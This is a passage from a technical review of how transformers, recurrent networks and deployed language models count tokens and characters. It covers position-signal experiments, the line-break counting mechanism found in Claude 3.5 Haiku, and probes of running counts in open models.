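| Shifted start | 46.1 | 48.6 | 51.9 | 98.9 | 83.8 |
| Modular (10) | 11.8 | 100 | 100 | 11.8 | 12.1 |
| Selective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.5 | 98.2 |
| Selective, modular (4) | 91.8 | 98.2 | 97.3 | 39.8 | 54.6 |

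These are the best results from five runs, each at its best checkpoint, so a typical run may do much worse. On the shifted start, for example, two-block sinusoidal models reached 78.7% in the best run but 2.0% in the median run. Four-block rotary models were much more consistent, with a median of 96.6%.

Within the training range, most models scored at or near 100%. The exceptions fit the averaging argument. In plain counting, models with no position signal or with rotary encoding scored 2%, the score a model gets by outputting the same number at all 50 positions. Rotary encoding does not help because it changes only the attention weights and leaves the value vectors identical. With a start token, both reached 100% within the training range but scored 0% beyond it.

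Learning the order of the numbers did not help either. The models recited the sequence up to 100 perfectly, yet none used it to count a 51st item. But experience with the helper item did carry over to the main item. Chang and Bisk later noticed that the lists in that task began with a number token, which may have served as a start token.

The success of rotary encoding on the shifted start fades as lists grow longer than those in training. After training on lists of 50, accuracy fell from 98.9% on lists of 100 to 22.1% on lists of 200. After training on lists of 25, it was 84.3% at 50, 30.9% at 100 and 11.4% at 200. Chang and Bisk know of no general solution to this task that a transformer could learn. If a model reads the count from the first token's share, longer lists are difficult because they produce smaller shares than the feed-forward layer was trained on. With at most 50 items, that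 share never falls below 1/51 in training.

### Why the best signal depends on the task

Modular counting over identical items is arithmetic on their positions. For example, if the count is modulo 10 and the numbering starts at 13, position 47 holds the 35th item, and the answer is 5. The model has to find the first token, subtract its position from the current one and add 1, using only the last digits.

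To test the first step separately, Chang and Bisk trained one-block models to mark the first of many identical tokens. Models with sinusoidal, learned or scalar signals succeeded on lists longer than those in training, while models with no signal or a rotary one never marked it correctly. For the second step, they plotted the internal vectors of two-block models along their two main directions of variation. With sinusoidal and learned signals, the vectors formed ten clusters, one for each last digit. The scalar signal produced no clusters, which probably explains why it works within the training range and fails outside it. High accuracy on this task is therefore poor evidence that a model counts items, since it can succeed without using them.

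Selective counting requires the opposite behaviour, because the model has to compare tokens by identity, wherever they are. The model also needs a reference, which the causal mask can provide when the tokens differ. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector stays unmixed, while later positions blend several tokens. Chang and Bisk found that a single head with four dimensions and no position signal could mark the first token perfectly in mixed lists. Without the mask, the same model scored 4% within the training range and 0% beyond it.

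Finding the first token takes up a block, and a start token makes that block unnecessary. One-block models on longer selective lists show the difference:

| Position signal | Without start token | With start token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 99.5% |
| Sinusoidal | 68.8% | 98.3% |
| Learned | 10.6% | 99.4% |
| Rotary | 29.9% | 68.2% |
| Scalar | 61.3% | 98.3% |

Without a start token, models with no position signal reached 94.1% with two blocks, whereas models with sinusoidal or learned signals needed four. Chang and Bisk suggest that models with these signals have to learn to ignore positions when they compare tokens. They attribute rotary encoding's poor results to its built-in preference for nearby tokens. As evidence, they show that attention scores between the same two tokens varied most with position in rotary models and least in models with learned signals. This is a correlation,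 and they leave room for other causes.

Another approach changes what the position signal measures. *Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a signal that advances only at tokens the model selects, so the position number can be a count of items. The method solved a counting task on which common position signals failed. The architecture adds up the items, so attention does not have to recover their number from an average.

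### Counting inside marked regions

Golkar, Bietti and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Counting*, examined how trained models count when only some occurrences matter. Each input was a string of 512 tokens (0s, 1s and square brackets) containing four separate bracketed regions, and the model had to output the number of 1s in each region. An encoder with one block and one head processed the string. A decoder then received four region labels and used one more head to attend to the encoder's vectors.

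The best causal models were close to 100% accurate, while bidirectional models, which have no causal mask, did very badly. The mask helps, even though it only removes information, because the model must assign a 1 to a region. This is easy when each position can attend only to the brackets before it.

In the best model, which had a start token and no position signal, each 1 attended only to earlier brackets. A 1 in the first region has one opening bracket before it and no closing bracket, so the opening brackets' share is 1. The share is 2/3 in the second region, 3/5 in the third and 4/7 in the fourth. A 1 between regions has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets before it, so the share is 1/2. The decoder can therefore determine from this one average whether a 1 lies inside a region and, if so, which one.

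For each region label, the decoder's head attended to the 1s in that region and to the start token. The main models had no feed-forward layer in the decoder, so Golkar and colleagues could write the output for c ones as a sum:

softmax(c·a₁·v₁ + a₀·v₀)

Here a₁ is the attention weight of each 1, and a₀ is the attention weight of the start token. The vectors v₁ and v₀ hold what a 1 and the start token add to the scores of the possible counts. The scores in v₁ rise with the count and those in v₀ fall. Adding 1s shifts weight from v₀ to v₁, so a larger count gets the highest score. This formula closely matched the trained model's output. The peak in the scores became wider at high counts, as expected if neighbouring counts have almost the same attention shares.

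Adding a feed-forward layer to the decoder left the attention patterns much the same. The new layer still received the count as a balance between the 1s and a reference, but the model now used the closing brackets as the reference and ignored the start token.

The choice of reference determines which new inputs a model can handle. Golkar and colleagues tested their models on strings of 300 tokens and on strings with three regions. Models that used the start token handled both. Those that used closing brackets failed with three regions, because the training strings always had four. If each bracket has a fixed weight relative to a 1, thirty 1s and three brackets give the same mixture as forty 1s and four brackets. Models that used the 0s, which make up roughly half the string, failed on shorter strings. All three solutions did well on the training distribution, so ordinary test accuracy could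 not distinguish them.

Training can also give the reference token too little weight. When Shaffy and colleagues trained their one-layer softmax model by gradient descent, its vectors soon grew long enough, but the reference token's weight relative to a counted item grew far more slowly. Most of the trained models came close to correct rounding but did not reach it.

Position signals also mattered. Models with a learned vector for each position attended to particular places in the string, although no place mattered more than another, and only estimated the counts. The best rotary models relied on the components that rotate most slowly, so they worked in the same way as models with no position signal. Rotary models also found good solutions more often. ALiBi, which lowers attention to distant tokens, worked only when its effect was weak.

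These findings are compatible with rotary encoding's failure at selective counting. In that experiment, rotary models failed only on lists longer than those in training, whereas Golkar and colleagues tested strings of the training length and shorter.

The theoretical explanation for why bidirectional models fail is less complete than the experimental evidence. Without a position signal, these models cannot distinguish one order of tokens from another, so they cannot assign 1s to regions. For models with learned positions, Golkar and colleagues argue that imitating a causal mask exactly requires at least as many dimensions as the string has tokens, but an approximate mask might be enough for counting. A bidirectional rotary model can in some cases distinguish tokens before the current one from tokens after it, although they claim it cannot. For example, if a query and key are 90° apart before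 rotation and each position shifts the angle by 10°, keys three places before and three places after end up at 60° and 120° from the query, so their scores have opposite signs.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a hidden state, so it can count by adding a fixed amount to that state for every item. The simplest version, the RNN, computes

hₜ = σ(W·hₜ₋₁ + U·xₜ + b)

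where xₜ is the new token, hₜ₋₁ the previous state and σ a non-linear function. The LSTM, from 1997, adds gates that control what the state keeps and what it takes in. Chang and Bisk trained both on their counting tasks, along with three newer designs: S4, Mamba and RWKV-v6. The newer designs update their state linearly, which makes it possible to process all tokens of a training text in parallel.

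The table shows accuracy beyond the training range, again for the best of five runs. Here the older networks have one layer and the newer ones have four.

| Task | RNN | LSTM | S4 | Mamba | RWKV-v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper item | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.5 | 100 |
| Shifted start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| Modular (10) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 16.6 | 12.8 |
| Selective | 94.5 | 100 | 72.9 | 97.0 | 100 |
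| Selective, modular (4) | 100 | 100 | 37.8 | 59.7 | 56.8 |

A single LSTM layer solved every task. Chang and Bisk attribute the weaker results of the newer networks to their less flexible state updates. Linearity alone cannot explain those results, because S4 is also linear and was perfect at modular counting. The comparison with transformers is slightly uneven, since Chang and Bisk tuned the learning rate, width and other settings for each recurrent design but describe only one configuration for the transformers. Better tuning is unlikely to raise 0% or 12% to 100%, but it might narrow the smaller gaps.

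Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, offer a more specific explanation. They compared three newer designs under identical training: xLSTM, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Several of the researchers work at NXAI, a company that develops xLSTM. All three designs store information roughly as

new state = f × old state + i × new item

where f controls how much the model keeps and i how much it writes. Exact counting requires f = 1 and a constant i. xLSTM sets the two separately. Mamba-2 computes both from the same quantity, and its equations imply f = e^(−a·i), where a is a learned constant. With a = 0.01 and i = 1, the total is about 63 after 100 items and 87 after 200, and it can never exceed 101. Neighbouring counts therefore crowd together, much as they do under softmax.

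Gated DeltaNet partly erases the value stored under a key before writing to that key again. This helps it replace old facts but makes it harder to add up identical items. If each write replaces a tenth of the stored value, ten identical items bring the value to 65% of its limit and twenty bring it to 88%.

The experiments supported this analysis. Hartl and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens and tested on up to 2,048. On strings of a's followed by equally many b's, Mamba-2 fell from 100% to 24%, while a version of xLSTM with only linear layers still reached 89%. On a majority task, Gated DeltaNet ended at 27% and this xLSTM at 76%. This xLSTM failed at parity. A hybrid that also had non-linear recurrent layers solved parity at every length, but it counted less accurately on the hardest long inputs.

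The linear xLSTM's memory is a form of attention without softmax, since it adds up items instead of averaging them. Its results are consistent with those of the coloured-grid experiments by Ouellette and colleagues, but the xLSTM comparison included no softmax transformer, so it does not isolate the effect of softmax.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer applies the same block several times, so it might learn to count by repeating an "add one" step. Berni, Vullo and Kavuncu (2026), in *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers*, tested this on the shifted-start task, training on sequences of up to 25 tokens and testing on sequences of 200. An ordinary model reached 23.5% with one block and 26.7% with four separate blocks. A single block reached 26.2% when looped four times and 26.0% when looped eight times.

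The loops repeat over depth, not over the text. Each pass processes all positions together, so nothing forces the model to add one per item. Looping did help with a task that requires 32 successive look-ups in a text, where six passes through one block reached about 66% and six separate blocks reached 61%, but each was run only once. The counting test was also hard, because it used eight times the training length, a ratio at which Chang and Bisk's rotary models had dropped to 11.4%. Looping might still help with counting at more moderate lengths.

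### Design choices compared

| Design choice | What it enables | What it blocks or leaves unsolved | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask | Finding the first token in mixed text; assigning items to regions | Identical items still look alike without a start token or suitable position signal | First-token test by Chang and Bisk; marked regions by Golkar and colleagues |
| Start token | A stable reference; selective counting with one block | Plain counts above the training range stay at 0% | Selective and plain counting by Chang and Bisk |
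| No position signal | Comparing tokens by identity on longer lists | Modular counting of identical items | Selective and modular counting by Chang and Bisk |
| Sinusoidal or learned positions | Modular counting through position arithmetic | Selective counting takes more blocks without a start token | Selective and modular counting by Chang and Bisk |
| Rotary positions | Shifted-start counting at twice the training length | Selective counting on longer lists | Shifted-start and selective counting by Chang and Bisk |
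| Non-linear recurrence (LSTM) | All the counting tasks with one layer | Parallel processing of a training text | Recurrent comparison by Chang and Bisk |
| Linear recurrence with separate gates (xLSTM) | Running totals at 16 times the training length | Parity, unless the model also has non-linear layers | Length tests by Hartl and colleagues |
| Linked gates or overwriting (Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet) | With overwriting, replacing stored information | Accurate totals on long inputs | Length tests by Hartl and colleagues |
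| Looping one block | Repeated look-ups | No gain in shifted-start counting at eight times the training length | Loop comparison by Berni and colleagues |

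## Character counting for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in October 2025 by Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, is the fullest account of counting inside a deployed language model. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, counts the characters in a line to predict line breaks. Attention heads do most of this counting, and feed-forward layers add comparatively little.

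### The task

Much of the text that models train on has a fixed line width, including source code, old emails and court rulings. To continue such a text correctly, a model must output a newline token whenever the next word would run past the margin. The input doesn't include the line width or the number of characters in each token.

One prompt in the study has a limit of 50 characters per line, and its last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead of 13, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits.

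The model therefore needs the character count, the line width, the difference between them and the length of a word it has not yet written. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, where the last word of each line fitted and the next word did not.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width and, by the third line, predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. The researchers chose the task partly because they expect mechanisms to be clearer for behaviour that is frequent in training and that the model performs well. This choice limits how far the results apply to counting tasks that are rare in training text.

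### A count on a curve

A linear probe on the residual stream after the second block predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Even so, the model represents the count along several directions, not along a single one as in the one-neuron designs of Behrens and colleagues. The researchers averaged the internal vectors separately for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of these averages, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It took six components to account for 95% of the variance. Within this six-dimensional subspace, the averages lie in order along a twisting curve.

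On the curve, the vectors for all counts have similar lengths but point in different directions, so normalisation preserves the count, and the curve uses only six dimensions. On a straight line, where each character would add the same step, the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1, and normalisation would erase most of that difference, as it did in the coloured-grid experiments. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use up much of the residual stream.

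Squeezing the counts into six dimensions also makes the curve ripple. The cosine similarity of two counts' vectors (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) is high for neighbouring counts, falls below zero for counts further apart, and rises above zero again for counts further apart still. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern without a language model by taking 150-dimensional vectors that overlap only with their neighbours and keeping the five most important dimensions.

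Such curves may also originate in the training data. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them. From this symmetry, they prove that word-embedding models arrange the months in a circle. The proof does not directly explain the curve in Haiku, because a character count is not a word with its own co-occurrence statistics.

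The researchers found the curve using sparse features. These are directions in a separately trained dictionary that describes each internal vector with a few active entries. Ten of the dictionary's 10 million features respond to the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths locate the count between them. Together, the ten features closely reproduce the curve.

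*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this kind of coverage by overlapping local detectors "tiling". In its tests on artificial data, the number of features the dictionary could use at once affected how well a small group of features spanned a curve, so the number ten could partly result from the dictionary used. However, dictionaries of different sizes produced features with very similar ranges in Haiku.

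The features also helped the Anthropic team find the mechanism. The team had made little progress with probes and patching alone. They had been probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of line position and line width.

### How attention adds up token lengths

The counting starts from the embeddings, which already contain information about token length. The average embeddings for each token length from 1 to 14 characters form a roughly circular pattern. The first attention layer therefore receives the length of each token and has to add these lengths up, although softmax produces averages.

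The newline before the current line supplies the missing reference, much as a start token did in the small models. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with an idealised head. At the start of a line, the head attends only to the newline, whose value vector is zero. Each later token takes a fixed share α of the attention away from the newline and has a value vector proportional to its length in characters. The output is then α times the number of characters. With α = 0.05, a line of 42 characters gives 2.1, and multiplying by 20 recovers the count. After 1/α tokens, here 20, no attention remains on the newline.

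Softmax with fixed scores would not keep α constant, because each new token reduces the share of all the others. Haiku's heads instead specialise in different parts of the line. Each head attends only to the newline for the first s tokens. After that, its attention gradually moves to the most recent tokens, up to a window of r tokens. Since an average token has about four characters, the position of this attention already gives a rough count:

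1. If all the attention is on the newline, the line has few tokens, and the head supports counts near 4s.
2. If no attention is left on the newline, the line has at least s + r tokens, and the head supports counts near 4(s + r).
3. If the attention is divided, the output is a mixture of the two.
4. Short tokens in the window shift the estimate down, and long tokens shift it up.

One head in the first block, L0H1, attends to the newline for about four tokens, during which it raises the scores of counts from 5 to 20 and lowers those of counts from 30 to 80. Once its attention has left the newline, it raises the score of a count of about 40, as expected for eight tokens of five characters each. It shifts this support to counts between 10 and 35 if the tokens in its window have fewer than four characters, and towards counts above 40 if they have five or more.

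L0H1 alone gives a crude estimate, but the other heads transition at different places in the line. To measure their joint accuracy, the researchers added the heads' outputs, compared the sum with a probe direction for each count, and took the best match as the prediction. Five heads in the first block reached an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two blocks reached 0.97. The second-block heads work in a similar way but also use the estimate from the first block. Over the first four blocks, the vectors for neighbouring counts become easier to distinguish.

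The heads' outputs therefore contain enough information for a good estimate. The 0.97 and the linear probe's 0.985 come from different prediction methods, so the gap between them does not measure the feed-forward layers' contribution.

### Why one head cannot draw the curve

A head in the first block outputs a weighted average of the newline's value vector and the value vectors of recent tokens. As the line grows, weight shifts from the newline to the tokens, so the average output moves along a nearly straight segment. Once this shift is complete, the average output hardly moves, apart from corrections for token length.

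Two simplified heads are enough to produce a bend, for example if the first moves its attention off the newline between tokens 0 and 4 and writes along one direction, and the second does so between tokens 4 and 8 and writes along a perpendicular direction.

| Tokens since the newline | First head | Second head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |
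| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

The first head gives the same output for four, six and eight tokens, and the second gives the same output for zero, two and four. Their sum is different for each of the five counts and traces a path with a corner at (1, 0). With more heads and more gradual transitions, the path becomes a smooth curve through several dimensions.

When the researchers projected the outputs of Haiku's attention heads into the subspace of the count probes, each first-block head's output lay almost along a straight ray, and only their sum was curved. Second-block heads produced curved outputs individually because their inputs were already curved.

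### What feed-forward layers do in the count

Gurnee and colleagues found that attention outputs affect the character-count representation four times as much as feed-forward layers do, so they left feed-forward layers out of their analysis of the count. The feed-forward contribution is small but not zero, and the study does not explain what it does. It might sharpen the estimate or correct for unusual tokens, but no experiment distinguishes between these possibilities.

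As the researchers note, the argument that Haiku needs many heads depends on this contribution being small, because a feed-forward layer could bend a straight line without a second head. Let y be the number of tokens so far, stored along one direction. One hidden neuron computes max(0, y) and writes it along (1, 0). Another computes max(0, y − 4) and writes it along (−1, 1). At y = 4 the sum is (4, 0), and at y = 8 it is 8·(1, 0) + 4·(−1, 1) = (4, 4). These two neurons trace the same corner as the two heads in the table.

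Transformers in general therefore don't need to distribute counting across attention heads, although Haiku learned to do so in training. The study does not explain why it learned this solution. One plausible factor is that a single head would have to produce a steady total over the whole line before the feed-forward layer could bend it into a curve, and softmax makes such a total hard to maintain in long lines.

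The task also reduces the need for a large feed-forward layer. Unlike the histogram task, it does not require the model to match equal tokens, so the layer does not have to store an inventory.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Attention also compares the count with the line width. Newline tokens have separate features that respond to the length of the line they end, and the vectors for different widths form a second curve. Heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads form a query from the current token's count and a key from the line width encoded at the newline.

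Before a boundary head acts on them, the vectors for a character count and the equal line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's query and key matrices rotate the curves on which these vectors lie so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the line width.

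A circle is enough to show why the rotation helps. Suppose that counts and widths from 1 to 150 lie on a circle, with 2.4° for each character, and that the head rotates the counts by eight characters. The attention score for count i and width k is then proportional to

cos(2.4° × (i + 8 − k))

The score is highest when k − i = 8, as in the "aluminum" prompt with 42 characters out of 50. If the count and the width were single numbers, the score would be proportional to i × k, so it would rise steadily with both rather than peak at a particular difference.

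The peak on a plain circle is very broad. With 20 characters out of 50, the score is still 0.60 of its maximum. The additional dimensions of Haiku's curve narrow the peak, but the ripples add weaker peaks elsewhere. Softmax reduces their effect.

One boundary head still cannot measure the remaining space precisely. In one set of three heads, the first gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20, the second head's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum lies on a curve in two dimensions, with the possible numbers of characters remaining evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions capture 92% of the variance in the vectors for characters remaining. Haiku has several such sets of heads, in different layers.

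### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, some features respond to the space remaining on the line, regardless of the next word. Later features respond to both. The most influential feature for the "aluminum" prompt activates when the likely next word is too long for the line. It raises the score of the newline and lowers the score of "aluminum". Other features do the reverse when the next word just fits.

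The model's internal vectors make this last comparison easy. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these vectors at about 90% of the model's depth, for every combination of characters remaining and next-token length up to 15. The two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so each can change without affecting the other. The line has to break when the next token is longer than the space remaining, and this arrangement lets a single plane separate those cases from the rest.

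On real text, this plane had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that in 91% of random pairs of one position with a line break and one without, the position with the break scored higher. The errors include cases where Haiku predicted a different next word and errors from the simplified three-dimensional classifier.

A feed-forward neuron suits this step well, since max(0, ℓ − r) stays at zero until the word is too long. The study identifies features that behave this way but does not assign the calculation to particular neurons. Its finding that attention dominates applies only to building the count, not to this final decision.

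The mechanism also depends on a specific next word. A model could instead move probability to the newline from every word that is too long to fit. When the researchers removed the newlines from a prompt and compared the predictions, they found no sign that Haiku uses this more general method.

### Interventions and misleading characters

Two experiments show that Haiku uses the count subspace. In the first, the researchers removed the subspace from an early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. In the second, they replaced the average vector for 42 characters in the "aluminum" prompt with the average for other counts in three adjacent early layers, and adjusted the previous token to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether Haiku broke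 the line. Similar experiments on the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining had a similar effect.

The rule for individual counting heads has less direct support. It is inferred from the heads' weights, average attention patterns and projected outputs. These all agree, but they don't show what happens when a head stops working.

The heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead on other kinds of text. This string marks positions in lists of code changes, where it can make sense to start counting after it. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the same heads attended to it and the newline prediction failed.

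They then tried 180 different two-character strings in the same places. The newline originally had a probability of 0.79, and it remained the top prediction with most strings. The few that strongly disrupted it were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention away from the usual positions also tended to reduce the newline's probability more. This correlation could have another explanation, since code symbols may also make wrapped prose seem less likely to continue.

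Another test fits the counting explanation better. When the researchers asked Haiku directly which of two texts was shorter, inserting "@@" changed its answer. If the part after "@@" was longer than the alternative, Haiku chose the alternative, as expected if it measured length from "@@" onwards.

Noise in the count also limits what the early layers can do. After the second block, probes trained to pick one of the 150 counts were typically off by five characters. In the "aluminum" prompt, an error of one character could change the decision. Later layers may improve the estimate, and a probe's error need not equal the model's own. The study does not establish how Haiku handles this uncertainty, how it combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it treats words of several tokens.

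### Evidence from open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the line-break test on models with public weights. It used 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters and trained linear probes at each layer to predict the character count.

| Model | Correct newlines | Best probe R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
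| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across four sizes | 0.363 | 6 |

The smaller of the two Pythia models had a slightly better probe score but placed far fewer newlines correctly, so a readable count is not enough for accurate line breaks. Size does not explain all the differences either. The largest GPT-2 did much worse than the far smaller Pythia-410m, which T-Tech suspects is due to differences in training data. In the stronger models, the average vectors again formed an ordered curve, usually with most of its variance in three dimensions instead of six. In every model, the best layer came after the first two.

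Every line in this experiment had the same width, so the character count and the number of characters remaining could each be calculated from the other. The probes could have picked up either quantity, and a similar confusion misled the Anthropic team at first. The results are also correlational, and T-Tech did not examine individual attention heads.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added causal tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Three principal components at layer 5 explained 96.8% of the variance between the average vectors for different counts, and these averages formed a helix. Removing the three directions at a line width of 150 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. These results support the finding that the model uses a low-dimensional representation of the count.

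Their other results make it less clear that the shape of the curve is what matters. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the internal vectors towards an ideal helix, without rewarding correct newlines. Across all widths, the average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But training a linear probe's output to equal the count, with no helix, reduced it to 7.9. When the researchers copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error only fell to 12.9. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from changes outside those three coordinates.

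The helix also describes only a limited range of counts. It accounted for 69% of the variance in individual vectors for counts of 20 to 150, but 18% for counts of 20 to 300. The curve did not continue into a second turn in the same three dimensions.

Evidence that attention heads make the comparison comes from a larger open model. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. They copied internal vectors from a prompt with a shorter target length into one with a longer target. The last word then became likely at the shorter length, but only if they made the change at layer 18 or earlier. In layer 18, three heads read the target length, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached.

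The same heads work when the prompt does not state a length. Given two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would end at about the same length. When Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the vectors at the closing marks of strings of 30 to 50 characters with those from strings of 10 to 24, the model predicted that the third string would end at roughly the shorter length. The heads' queries and keys formed two aligned curves with ripples, as in Haiku. Probes built from the heads' outputs also responded near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so the replication is only partly independent.

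The geometry carries over less well to other ordered quantities. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examined bracket depth, code indentation, table positions and the size of numbers in two Gemma models and Qwen3-4B. It found no ordered curve for the size of numbers. For bracket depth, one component accounted for over 90% of the variance, which Bassi and Tomar interpret as a replication of the curve in Haiku. But in the Gemma model for which they show the similarities, depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction and only depth 0 is clearly separate. This looks more like a representation of whether a token is inside any bracket than a curve that separates the depths.

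None of these follow-up studies compares how much attention and feed-forward layers contribute to the count, so the fourfold difference has been shown only in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

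## Where open models keep a running count of list items

Studies of open models have looked for a similar running count in lists of items.

### Answers without written steps

Yehudai and colleagues tested the query count on Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. They gave it arrays of numbers, asked how often one number occurred, and told it to reply with a single number. As they raised the number of distinct tokens T, they lengthened the arrays to 10T, so the expected count stayed at ten. A control set had the same lengths and expected count but only two distinct tokens. With T = 20, for example, both kinds of array hold 200 numbers, about ten of which match the queried number. The remaining numbers, roughly 190, are all identical in the control array but include nineteen different values in the other.

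Gemini's average error over 100 arrays per setting grew with T and was lower on the two-token arrays, so the errors depend on the variety of the other items as well as on length. Interference between overlapping embeddings would have this effect, but so would any other difficulty in picking out the matching items. The test can't separate these explanations because it measures only Gemini's answers.

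The current version of the paper uses four small open models instead: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3.5 Mini. The arrays have 5 to 30 numbers drawn from 2, 4 or 8 distinct values. This design separates the factors less well, because using more distinct values also lowers the average count. In an array of 30, that count is about 15 with two distinct values and about 4 with eight. Each setting has only ten arrays.

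Models from 2026 still lose count, even when all the items are the same. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) gave 205 models strings such as "a, a, a" at increasing lengths and asked for the count as one integer. It defines a model's counting capacity as the length up to which the model gives the exact count more often than not. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, GPT-5.4 reached 208 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which reasons before it answers, reached 352. Switching reasoning off left the median unchanged in 77 models that allow both modes, so reasoning does not set the typical limit.

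Newer models also count less accurately when a list contains different items. Dai and Fan tested six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on lists that mixed a target item with distractors. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts far below those the same models handled reliably in uniform lists.

### Reading a count with CountScope

In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) looked for the count inside open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B but also Llama 3, both from 2024. They used lists of one to nine fruits separated by commas. When a list repeated one fruit, Qwen2.5 counted correctly 92% of the time and Llama 3 94%.

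The logit lens and the tuned lens gave noisy results for numbers, so the researchers built a tool called CountScope, in which the model itself does the decoding:

1. Run the model on a list, such as nine apples, and record the internal vectors of one token, say the fifth apple, at every layer.
2. Write a short second prompt that contains one placeholder item and asks how many items there are.
3. Run the model on this prompt, but replace the placeholder's vectors with the recorded ones.
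4. Read the number that the model gives, and its probability.

The second prompt contains one item, so the correct answer without the copy is 1. If the model answers 5, the fifth apple's vectors contained enough information to produce a 5. Unlike a linear probe, CountScope detects only counts that the model can turn into an answer. CountScope does not show that the model uses this token when it answers the original question.

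The table gives the probability of decoding the number k from the k-th item, and from the comma just before that item, in Qwen2.5-7B.

| k | Item, repeated fruit | Comma before it, repeated fruit | Item, all fruits different | Comma before it, all fruits different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
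| 6 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

In a list that repeats the word "apple", the model stores the running count at every apple. In a list of different fruits, it stops storing the count at the items from about the sixth onwards but continues to store it at the commas. Each comma after the first holds the number of the item that follows it. Commas are convenient to count because they are the same token whatever fruits surround them, so the model does not have to recognise different words as items of one kind.

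### How much the models depend on commas

Hasani and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5 uses the commas to count by overwriting every comma's vectors with those of the first comma. The probability of the correct count fell by 0.75 in repeated lists and by 0.97 in lists of different fruits. In repeated lists, the drop grew from 0.26 for three items to nearly 1 for six or more.

Changing the text itself gave a more complicated result. The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports accuracy on repeated lists with irregular or missing commas, here with the question after the list:

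| Commas | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 92% | 94% |
| None | 97% | 19% |
| Some deleted | 56% | 8% |
| Some repeated | 8% | 56% |
| Some replaced by other separators | 8% | 17% |

Qwen2.5 can count repeated items without any commas, but extra commas make it miscount. Llama 3 depends much more on commas. The choice of separator also affects counting in newer models. In Dai and Fan's tests, one frontier model counted to 89 with commas between the items, but only to 19 with section signs.

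### Moving a count into another list

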